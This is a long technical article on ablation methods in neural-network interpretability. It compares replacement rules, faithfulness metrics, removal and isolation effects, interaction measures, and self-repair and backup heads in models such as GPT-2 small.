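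*Causal scrubbing* treats drawing the replacement values jointly or separately as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Joint draws preserve the correlations among the silenced units, but they also allow those units to all support the same wrong answer. In an α sweep, low accuracy under joint draws may therefore mean only that one unit can't outweigh all the others.

The damage also depends on how similar the inputs are. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a task whose prompts all followed one template, but much more on a task with several templates, where the replacement activation could come from a quite different word.

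### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured by the best performance the network could have achieved without it. If two ablations both remove all of the component's information about the input and one does more damage, the missing information can't explain the extra damage. They prove that no such ablation does less damage than replacing the component's output with the constant that minimizes expected loss. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average over many constants, so the best constant does at least as well.

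One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Anna and Ben go to a shop, Anna buys a present, and the model must name Ben as the recipient. The test covered each attention head and each block of neurons between attention layers, 156 components in all. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured for that component under the older rules was therefore a side effect of the replacement value.

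Choosing a constant to minimize loss can also hide a unit's role. In the M1, M2 and M3 example, setting M2 to zero brings M3 into use and preserves performance. The optimal constant must do at least as well as zero, so optimal ablation would also make M2 look irrelevant. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may elicit mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, but they consider this unlikely on complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. Their argument is weaker for backups that are already active, like the eight induction heads that Singh and colleagues found could compensate for one another.

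The constants can also supply answers themselves. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of the test questions. Fifteen constants that jointly favour "yes" would give 90% accuracy even if the isolated head did nothing. The remedy is to measure a baseline in which that head is ablated too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses mean ablation, includes such a baseline in its measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full network:

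faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full network's score − score with everything ablated).

If the full network scores 95%, the isolated head 92% and the baseline 90%, the head recovers only two of the five points between the baseline and the full network, so its faithfulness is 40% despite its high accuracy. With optimal ablation, the constants must be fitted separately for the baseline, because the best values depend on which parts are left working.

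Optimal ablation is therefore better suited to the isolated end of the sweep, where the aim is to learn what one unit can do when the others provide no information. It is less suited to testing whether the intact network relies on a unit.

### Six choices that move the score

The choice of replacement value is one of several decisions that can change the result. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six such decisions and find that seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

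| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole heads, the separate inputs to each head, neurons or sparse features |
| Component | A part's whole output (a node), one connection between two parts (an edge) or a full path from input to output (a branch) |
| Value | Zero, mean, resampled or noisy |
| Token positions | Every word, or only the words where the circuit supposedly operates |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered input |
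| Set | Intervene on the circuit, or on everything outside it |

Three published circuits have been retested. The best known performs the indirect object task in GPT-2. Its discoverers reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. In that test, they replaced each attention head's whole output with its mean, except for the circuit's heads at the token positions the circuit specifies.

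When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with means, though for cut connections the difference was not statistically significant. Intervening at every token position also lowered the scores. Scores varied so much between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, that a good average hid many prompts on which the circuit did not match the model.

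Even the order of averaging affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

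Another circuit completes the documentation of Python functions in a small four-layer model. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads. Cutting connections instead made the circuit look considerably worse when the replacement values were resampled, but better when they were means. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions also had a large effect.

The last circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Under resampling, its accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The resampled values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a complete circuit.

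Which circuit is correct can depend on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer, its weights compiled from a known program, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so a correct circuit has to include the connection. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so a correct circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When tested against the resampling circuit and set to cut connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

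When the other heads are set to zero, an isolated head must supply everything they normally contribute, including anything that is constant across the task, such as a signal that the next word should be a name. Setting the other heads to their means preserves that signal, so the isolated head doesn't have to supply it. A claim about what the head can do therefore needs to state whether the others were set to zero or to their means.

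### Why isolation is the harder case

On the summed path, ablation shifts a layer's output by α times the total difference between the replacement values and the outputs they replace, so the shift is greatest when the unit is fully isolated. If each of 16 heads typically differs from its own mean by a vector of length 1, replacing one head with its mean shifts the layer's output by 1. Isolating one head by replacing the other 15 with their means shifts the output by about 3.9 if the 15 differences are unrelated, and by 15 if they all point the same way. Zero ablation also removes the heads' average contribution, which usually makes the shift larger.

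Even if each replacement value is realistic, the combination may not be. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a disc of radius r that contains every natural pair of activations. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper also extends the result to nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

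The same geometry is a reason to use joint draws when isolating a unit. In a 16-dimensional ball instead of a disc, keeping one coordinate and taking the other 15 from a single input gives a point at most 1.41r from the centre, while taking every coordinate from a different input can give a point 4r away.

Grant and colleagues call a shift outside the natural range harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs never use. With a pernicious shift, an isolated head might produce the right answer through a mechanism that plays no part in the intact network.

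Measuring how far an activation is from natural ones is a poor way to detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through them. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, with 0.5 as chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions that had used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

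Their own test restricts later neurons to the ranges they have in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. That is reassuring for ordinary experiments, but they changed the activation at one point in the network at a time, so their figure may not apply to silencing nearly every head in a layer.

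A high score in isolation can also result from what ablation removes. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared several ways of choosing heads that matter for a language, keeping only the chosen heads and setting the others to zero. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set labelled "near-zero" retained the most accuracy on several languages. Yet removing the near-zero heads did much less damage than removing the heads in the proposed circuit. The paper attributes such results to redundancy or to the removal of interfering heads.

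### Repeating the sweep

The most useful check is to repeat the sweep with several rules for replacing the silenced units. On the summed path, the curves for all the rules start at the same point and separate only as the replacement values begin to affect the result. If the curves agree up to α = 0.6 and then diverge, the choice of rule affects conclusions about the isolated unit but not about the sweep up to that point.

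Some ablation findings stay the same when the replacement changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a chosen group of heads reduced its accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each input. Other findings depend more on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 heads by the damage from ablating each one alone, to test whether the ranking identified backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means.

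Using zero, mean and optimal ablation raises the number of runs per task for a 16-head layer from 161 to 481. Resampling with 20 random inputs for each test example adds another 3,200. Testing every rule at α = 1 first, then running the full sweep only for the units where the rules give different results, would take fewer runs.

Researchers should choose the reference inputs as carefully as the rule. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's score rose steadily as they used more examples to calculate the means, so a researcher should keep adding examples until the score levels off. Optimal constants should come from examples outside the test set, or they may fit its particular answers. Each rule also needs its own baseline with every unit ablated, including the one under test.

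Comparing a unit's scores under the different rules can help explain them. If a unit does well with the others at zero or their means, but badly under resampling, it can probably do the job, but the others' resampled values outweigh its output. Drawing the silenced values separately should then raise its score, as it did for the clue-reading units. If a unit does well only with optimal constants, the baseline will show how much of the score comes from the constants. If it does well only with zeros, the other units' average output may have been interfering with it. A researcher can test this by restoring their means one at a time.

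## Removing one unit and keeping only one

A sweep towards unit i ends with that unit alone, so it doesn't test what happens when the unit is removed. Removing a unit and keeping only that unit often lead to different conclusions about it, and the difference shows how much the unit duplicates the others or depends on them.

Write v(S) for the network's performance when only the units in the set S are active. The task, the score and the replacement values for silenced units stay fixed throughout. Then

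removal effect of i = v(all) − v(all but i)

isolation effect of i = v(i alone) − v(none).

Measuring both effects for every head in a 16-head layer takes 34 runs per task: one with all heads intact, one with every head silenced, 16 with one head removed and 16 with only one head kept. The run with every head silenced is the baseline for the isolation effect.

### Interaction terms

Performance can always be split into separate contributions and interactions. Each unit gets a term of its own, w(i) = v(i alone) − v(none), which is its isolation effect. Each pair gets the term

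w(i, j) = v(i and j) − v(i alone) − v(j alone) + v(none),

which is what the pair achieves beyond the sum of its members' separate contributions. Each group of three gets whatever its single and pair terms leave unexplained, and so on up to the full set. By construction, v(S) is v(none) plus every term whose units all belong to S.

Silencing unit i in the intact network deletes every term that contains i and no others. The removal effect is therefore the sum of all those terms, including w(i). Subtracting the isolation effect takes away w(i) and leaves the terms that i shares with other units:

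removal effect − isolation effect = sum of all interaction terms containing i.

Two units have only one interaction term. The table gives three cases in which the intact pair scores 1 and the silenced pair scores 0.

| Case | Removal effect | Isolation effect | Interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit suffices | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both units needed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

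Testing two units only by removing each one makes both look useless when either is enough on its own, and testing them only by isolating each one makes both look useless when both are needed. A negative interaction between the units indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates synergy.

Equal removal and isolation effects don't prove that a unit works independently. Suppose unit 1 duplicates unit 2, with a pair term of −1, and complements unit 3, with a pair term of +1. The terms cancel, so unit 1's removal and isolation effects are equal even though it interacts with both other units.

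A unit can also matter when both effects are zero. If a task requires any 6 of 16 heads, removing one head leaves 15, which is enough, and keeping only one leaves too few. Neither test shows an effect for any head, even though removing all 16 destroys the ability.

### When a network multiplies two outputs

Suppose a network multiplies the outputs of two units, each of which is 1, so the intact output is 1. On the averaged path with N = 2, the favoured unit has weight α + (1 − α)/2 = (1 + α)/2 and the other has (1 − α)/2. If the network multiplies the two weighted outputs, the result is

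(1 + α)/2 × (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α²)/4.

This equals 1/4 at α = 0, and dividing by that value gives the normalized curve 1 − α². The curve falls slowly at first, to 99% of its starting value at α = 0.1 and 75% at α = 0.5, then reaches zero at α = 1. It is the same whichever unit the sweep favours. Each unit therefore looks useless alone, although removing either one from the intact network eliminates the output.

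On the summed path, the favoured unit stays at 1 and the other falls to 1 − α, so their product falls linearly to the same value, zero. This result depends on replacing the silenced unit's value with zero. Holding that unit at its mean, which here is 1, would leave the output unchanged and hide its dependence on the unit.

### What a Shapley value averages

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each unit a single number. For unit i, it is the average change in performance when that unit is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching the units on one at a time. The values for all the units add up to v(all) − v(none), the total gain in performance from having every unit on rather than none.

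With two units, unit i is turned on first in half the orders, where it contributes its isolation effect, and last in the other half, where it contributes its removal effect. Its Shapley value is the average of the two effects. This average is 0.5 in every row of the table, so it doesn't show whether the units are redundant, synergistic or independent. With 16 units, the isolation and removal effects each get only 1/16 of the weight, and the rest goes to the unit's contributions to groups of intermediate size. An exact calculation requires measuring performance on all 65,536 subsets of the heads, so sampling random orders is more practical.

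A curve can keep the information that the average discards. It plots the average gain from switching unit i on when each other unit is silenced independently with probability α. This gain is the removal effect at α = 0 and the isolation effect at α = 1. In between, an interaction term among unit i and k − 1 other units counts only when those others are all on, so its weight is (1 − α)^(k − 1). Averaged over α from 0 to 1, this weight is 1/k, which is also the share of the term that a Shapley value gives each unit in the group. The Shapley value is therefore the area under the curve.

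When either unit alone is enough, the curve rises from 0 to 1. When both units are needed, it falls from 1 to 0, and when each supplies half, it stays flat at 0.5. For the job that needs any 6 of 16 heads, the curve is zero at both ends and peaks at about 0.21 when α is 2/3, so a researcher who measured only the endpoints would miss it. This version of the sweep switches units fully on or off instead of fading them, so it also avoids half-strength outputs, but it needs many more runs.

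### Attention heads tested both ways

Michel and colleagues reduced one attention layer at a time to its best head and left the others intact. In 14 of the translation model's 18 attention layers, this kept the BLEU score within 0.25 points of normal. Reducing two other layers lowered the score by 1.31 and 1.55 points, and reducing the last of the layers that link the translation to the source sentence lowered it by 13.56. They ran the same test on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using a task that involves judging how one sentence bears on another. Reducing any one BERT layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

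These figures overstate how well the isolated heads perform, because Michel and colleagues used the same sentences to pick each layer's best head and to score it. When they picked the heads on separate data, keeping only one head still made no significant difference in any BERT layer, but it did make a significant difference in half of the translation model's layers.

The comparison is also with the full layer, so it doesn't measure an isolation effect. If a BERT layer still works with only one head, it might also work with none.

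The figures allow a rough check for interaction between heads. In the first encoder layer of the translation model, the changes from removing each of the 16 heads on its own add up to −0.40 points. If the effects were additive, removing all but one head would lower the score by at most about 0.5 points, whichever head was kept. The actual loss was 1.31 points even when the best head was kept. The heads in this layer therefore seem partly redundant, though the noise in 16 small differences makes the estimate uncertain.

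Layers also interact. Adding up BERT's single-layer results suggests that cutting each of the 12 layers to its best head would lower accuracy by about 3.3 points. Michel and colleagues didn't test that combination, but they pruned heads across the whole network, starting with those they estimated to be least important. They could remove about 40% of BERT's heads, and 20% of the translation model's, before performance dropped noticeably. Further pruning caused sharp drops, and they concluded that neither model could be reduced to one head per layer without retraining or substantial losses.

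The attention layers that link the translation to its source may resemble the case where any 6 of 16 heads are enough. Pruning hurt these layers sooner than the other kinds of attention, but the damage became catastrophic only after more than 60% of their heads were removed. A head in such a layer would look dispensable when removed alone and incapable when it was the only one kept.

The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied are closer to the either-or case. The network scored 98% with only the strongest of the eight heads active, and about the same with only that head removed. The intact network scored 99.99%, so the removal effect is one or two points. The isolation effect depends on the score with all eight heads silenced, which would be 50% if the network picked at random between the two labels in view, or 20% if it picked among all five possible labels. Even against the 50%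 baseline, the isolation effect is about 48 points, so the interaction terms containing this head add up to roughly −46 points or lower.

Isolating heads also ranked them more informatively than removing them, which could hardly rank them at all. Heads with greater induction strength (how much more attention they gave to the correct label than to the wrong one) were more accurate on their own.

"Alone" here means alone in the second layer. An induction head finds its match using information that first-layer heads copy forward from the previous item, and Singh and colleagues presume that neither kind of head is useful without the other. If so, the circuit would be redundant within its second layer and synergistic between layers. Whether a head seems able to work alone depends on which units the experimenter counts as the ensemble.

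Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the second-layer heads additive. That is compatible with a strongly negative interaction in accuracy, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. For example, when the clues agree, each of the three clue-reading units adds the same amount to the log-odds whether it works alone or with the others, so the interaction in log-odds is zero. Yet over all inputs, removing one unit lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while switching one on alone raises it 49 points above guessing. The apparent redundancy comes from using accuracy as the score. Reporting both effects in logits as well as accuracy helps to show whether the units overlap or the score has reached its ceiling.

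Singh and colleagues also trained the network from scratch with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, repeating this for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than all eight did together. A head's ability to learn the task alone is therefore a poor predictor of what it contributes after training alongside others.

### A literal average of sixteen heads

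In most transformers the heads are summed, but Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MJev-Spatial*, describe a model whose final step really is an average. The model answers spatial questions about images by scoring a list of candidate answers, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, ranges of length or regions of a picture. Sixteen heads each score every candidate, and the model averages the scores:

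score of candidate c = (1/16) × (sum of the 16 heads' scores for c).

To remove a head, Qin and colleagues subtracted its one-sixteenth share from this average and left the other heads' shares unchanged. The largest change on any classification benchmark was 0.20 percentage points. On a pointing benchmark, removing a head lowered the score by at most 0.51 points. On length estimation, the average error changed by at most 4 millimetres, and most of the changes were improvements.

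Removing single heads did so little because the heads scored the candidates in nearly the same pattern. Qin and colleagues compared the patterns of pairs of heads using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. The average was 0.994 for multiple-choice questions, 0.999 for pointing and 0.998 for lengths. The heads differed mainly in amplitude, with the weakest head's scores spread about a fifth as widely as the strongest's. Qin and colleagues read this as redundancy more than task-specific specialization.

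If the heads were exact copies apart from amplitude, the same candidate would come first after removing one head or keeping only one, though removing one would shrink the differences between candidates. The similarity figures therefore suggest that a single head would do nearly as well as all 16 on multiple-choice questions, but Qin and colleagues did not test any head alone or remove several together. Results might differ for pointing with several targets, because the model then applies a threshold that depends on the size of the scores.

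The missing test would take little computation for multiple-choice questions. The only step after averaging is comparing the candidates, so a researcher who has recorded the 16 heads' scores can calculate the result for every α, and for all 65,536 subsets of heads, without running the network again. The test would cover only the readout, so separate functions could still exist in the 31 layers before it, even if the heads all agree.

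### How far additive scores go

Interactions between units would matter less if we could usually predict the effect of removing several units together by adding up their separate contributions. The best evidence that we can comes from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024). Its method, COAR, gives each component of a network one score per input and predicts the effect of ablating any set of components by adding their scores.

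To estimate the scores for a given image, COAR sets a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero and records the margin, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for a wrong one. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, then uses linear regression to find the scores that best predict the margins. Shah and colleagues tested the scores on random subsets that were not used in the regression.

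On a ResNet-50 image classifier with 22,720 components, COAR's predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins when 5% of the components were silenced. Scores based on removing one component at a time reached only 0.34. On a smaller classifier with 2,306 components, COAR's correlation was 0.74 with 10% silenced, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%.

The additive scores were also good enough to choose useful joint ablations. Shah and colleagues used them to pick eight components of the ResNet-50 whose removal lowered accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. They had also planted a blue square in images to mislead another classifier. Silencing 25 chosen components of that classifier raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on other images by no more than one percentage point.

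These results support approximate additivity near the intact network. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half the variance unexplained, though errors in estimating the scores may account for some of that. Isolation is far outside the tested range. Keeping one of 2,306 components means silencing 99.96% of them, and keeping one of 16 heads means silencing 94% of the layer, whereas these tests silenced at most 15%. On the random-silencing curve, a COAR score describes a component's contribution at an α of about 0.05 or 0.10, while the isolation effect is at α = 1.

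A mathematical result gives reason to expect additivity to weaken as more units are removed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) describes this result, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, about swapping activations between inputs. The interaction is negligible where the network behaves like a linear function plus a constant, and it scales with the distance between the original activations and their replacements. Isolating one unit replaces nearly everything in the ensemble, so this distance is usually much larger than when a single unit is removed. A researcher could test how far additivity extends by repeating COAR's comparison at 25%, 50%, 75% and 94% of the heads in a layer.

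### Measuring the interaction

The simplest check for interactions between heads needs only one extra run. In the post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest ablating a group of heads together and comparing the change with the sum of the changes from ablating each head alone. If the two differ, some of the heads must interact, though the check doesn't show which. If they are equal, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel.

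Finding the interacting units means testing pairs. For units i and j, the pairwise interaction in the intact network is

v(all) − v(all but i) − v(all but j) + v(all but i and j).

A 16-head layer has 120 pairs, which is manageable. The ResNet-50 that Shah and colleagues studied has about 258 million.

Khemais measured this interaction between parts in different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the indirect object task. The interaction was measurably different from zero for three of the five name pairs tested. With the names Sarah and Tom, silencing both parts lowered the network's decision score by 0.117 less than the sum of the drops from silencing each part alone.

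Neither of two simple rules based on the separate losses predicted the sign of the interaction in all three cases. Three cases are too few to rule anything out, but Khemais also gives a structural reason to doubt that any simple rule exists. The interaction depends on how the first ablation changes the input to the later part and how sensitive the later part is to that change. Measuring each part alone reveals neither of these.

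Attention heads in one layer all read the same input, and the layer adds their outputs, so silencing one head doesn't change what the others in that layer compute. The heads interact only through later steps, such as normalization and the layers above, or through the score itself. Later units may also change their behaviour to compensate for the silenced head, which is known as self-repair.

Pairwise ablation can miss redundancy among three or more units. Suppose any one of three units is enough to do a job. Removing one or two of them leaves performance at 1, so the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for every pair, even though removing all three would destroy the ability. Starting from the silenced network reveals the redundancy, because w(i, j) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With eight overlapping induction heads, pairwise removals from the intact network could easily miss most of the redundancy.

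*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested pairwise ablation on a synthetic system with a known internal structure. A learned model used the results of some ablations to predict the results of untested ones. Over 30 repetitions, increasing the number of pairwise ablations from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.629 to 0.883.

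The method recovered redundant pairs well but did not reliably recover synergistic ones. Tomaszewski reports this as a failed hypothesis. One possible reason is that a synergistic pair resembles two units that are each critical for some other reason. In both cases, removing either unit destroys performance, and removing the other as well does no further harm. Redundant pairs are easier to recognize because removing either unit alone does no harm, but removing both does.

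Sobol indices measure interaction through variance instead of individual pairs. Let Y be the network's output as its units' values vary at random, and let Y′ be the output after redrawing unit i's value and keeping the rest. The two standard indices are

first-order index = Var(E[Y | uᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y)).

The first-order index is the share of the variance that unit i explains by itself. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the unit, so when the units vary independently, the difference between the two is the share due to interactions. For two independent units that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, adding their outputs gives each unit 0.5 on both indices. Multiplying the outputs gives each unit a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, because knowing one factor doesn't help predict the product, but changing it always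 changes the product.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) adapted the total index to transformers. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one attention group and one block of neurons per layer, and tested each group once by swapping in its output from a similar prompt and once by setting its output to zero. On factual questions, the block of neurons in the first layer had the highest swap index, but three standard importance measures, including zero ablation, ranked it 9th, 11th and 13th. Its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index, so wrong information from this block did more damage than no information.

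Guo and colleagues then varied which part of the question the swapped prompts shared. For the first block of neurons, keeping the same relation, such as "is a citizen of", reduced the swap index from 0.214 to 0.081, while keeping the same subject reduced it only to 0.172. For the attention group in the tenth layer (numbered 9 in the model), keeping the same subject reduced the index from 0.067 to 0.014, while keeping the same relation made little difference. The block of neurons and the attention group seem to carry different information, much as in a double dissociation.

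When Guo and colleagues held the outputs of late attention and late neuron blocks at their normal values, 82% of the effect of swapping the first block disappeared, measured by squared change in the output. Most of the first block's influence on the answer therefore passes through later parts. An experimenter who silenced those parts to isolate the first block would probably find that it did very little. Both of Guo and colleagues' indices are total indices, so each combines a part's own contribution with its interactions and doesn't identify which other parts it interacts with.

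The decomposition in the post by MacLeod and colleagues does separate them, and it can do so for a single input. For a function f of two inputs or components with current values x₀ and y₀, it splits the output into four parts: the average output, the effect of x₀ when y is typical, the effect of y₀ when x is typical, and an interaction that accounts for the remainder. If f multiplies x by y, the remainder works out to

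(x₀ − E[x]) × (y₀ − E[y]) − Cov(x, y).

Suppose x and y vary independently with means of 2 and 3, and their current values are x₀ = 4 and y₀ = 5. The output is their product, 20. The average output is 6, the effect of x₀ is (4 − 2) × 3 = 6, the effect of y₀ is (5 − 3) × 2 = 4, and the interaction is 2 × 2 = 4. For a function that only adds its inputs, the interaction is always zero. The same method works for three or more components, but the number of terms grows quickly.

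MacLeod and colleagues also define an average interaction, which is the expected output when x and y come from the same input minus the expected output when they come from separate inputs. If the output is the product of x and y, this is their ordinary covariance. The two expected outputs correspond to joint and separate draws in resample ablation, so a researcher who has run both can calculate the average interaction without further runs.

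Averaging over inputs can hide interactions that are visible on single inputs. If x and y are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the interaction in their product is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Its average is zero, even though x and y affect the output only through their interaction. Researchers should therefore record the size of the interaction on each input before averaging.

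## Units that change when others are silenced

Silencing an early unit changes the input that later units receive, so their outputs may change and offset part of the damage. This self-repair can make the silenced unit look less important than it was. It can also make a later unit seem to have always had a function that it took on only during the experiment.

Fixed redundancy can produce the same scores as self-repair. Suppose unit A comes before unit B, and the network scores 1 when it does the task. In a redundant network, both units always output 1, and a later step caps their total at 1. In a self-repairing network, B outputs 1 minus A's output, so it outputs 0 while A works and 1 when A is silenced. Both networks score 1 with both units on, 1 with either unit alone and 0 with neither, so they have the same removal effects, isolation effects and interaction terms.

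Freezing B distinguishes the redundant network from the self-repairing one. The experimenter records B's output in the intact network, silences A, and holds B at the recorded value. The redundant network still scores 1 because B was already performing the function, while the self-repairing network scores 0 because B can no longer change to compensate for A.

The formula for the summed path assumes that α changes only the strength of each unit, not its output. This is true of heads in one layer. If the ensemble covers several layers, uᵢ depends on α, and the unit left at α = 1 may compute something it never computed in the ensemble. In the self-repairing network, B scores perfectly in isolation even though it contributed nothing to the intact network. A sweep within one layer has a milder version of this problem. The isolated head's output stays the same, but later layers change their outputs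 when its neighbours are silenced, so the head's score also includes how those layers compensate.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect object task. Three heads, called name-movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. The researchers who discovered the circuit found that silencing these heads did surprisingly little damage. They also identified eight other heads, the backup name-movers, that contribute more when the first three are silenced.

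*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this shift again by calculating how much each head's output directly adds to the logit difference before and after setting the three primary name-movers to zero.

| Source | Intact network | Primary heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | +2.519 | 0 |
| 8 backup name-movers | +0.567 | +1.680 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | +0.392 |
| Whole network's logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 |

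The network lost a direct contribution of 2.519, but its logit difference fell by only 0.284, so changes elsewhere offset about 89% of the loss. The combined contribution of the documented backup heads rose by 1.113, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.165. Part of the second rise may come from heads that normally push against the right name, since such heads also weakened in the original study of the circuit when the name-movers were silenced.

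One backup head directly contributed 0.07 in the intact network and 0.21 after the name-movers were silenced. A researcher who isolated the backup head by silencing the name-movers would measure three times its normal contribution.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. It measured how each layer affected the logit of the model's most likely next word on 1,209 factual prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays.

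They compared a layer's direct effect on the logit with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the logit when one layer's output changes and every other layer keeps its normal output. They estimated it by converting the layer's output straight into logits. The total effect also includes the changes in later layers. They measured it by replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and letting the rest of the network run.

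Ablating a layer should also disrupt any later layers that rely on it, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. They recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

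They found a second kind of compensation. Late blocks of neurons often lower the logit of the most likely word, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that word was ablated.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. For example, if a layer directly adds 2 to the logit, removing it might lead later layers to add 1.4 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. Nearly all the compensation at that layer came from neurons suppressing the word less, rather than from attention heads taking over.

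McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a small model, y = x + f. Here x is the output of the ablated part, normally equal to u, and f is the response of later parts. In erasure, f = −x. In self-repair, f is 0 when x = u, and f is u otherwise. In both cases, setting x to zero leaves y unchanged.

The self-repair rule is all-or-nothing, but it has a gradual version, f = u − x. As x fades from u to 0, erasure rises from −u to 0 and gradual self-repair rises from 0 to u. They differ only in where they start, so an experimenter who records only the rise can't tell a unit that has stopped opposing the answer from one that has started to support it.

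The researchers who found the GPT-2 backups had suggested that dropout during training might have produced them. The model in the 2023 experiments was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor networks that keep working after the loss, but they did not test this. They studied whole layers of a single model, so their results don't show which heads or neurons compensate in other networks.

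### Finding backups by ablating twice

The damage from ablating a head in the intact network is a poor guide to whether it is a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that this can be true of every measurement made on one head at a time in the intact network. Its proof uses an output of the form

q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 while the primary unit works and 0 when it is silent, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. While q is 1, changing b has no effect, so the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant unit with the same activation. When q is 0, the whole output depends on b.

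The paper's method therefore tests every candidate twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed:

1. Choose the primary heads, here the three name-movers.
2. Run the intact network and record its logits for every possible next word.
3. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and measure how much the logits change.
4. Ablate the three primary heads together and record the new logits as a second reference.
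5. With the primary heads still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure the change from the second reference.
6. Subtract the size of the change in step 3 from the size in step 5, and rank the heads by the result.

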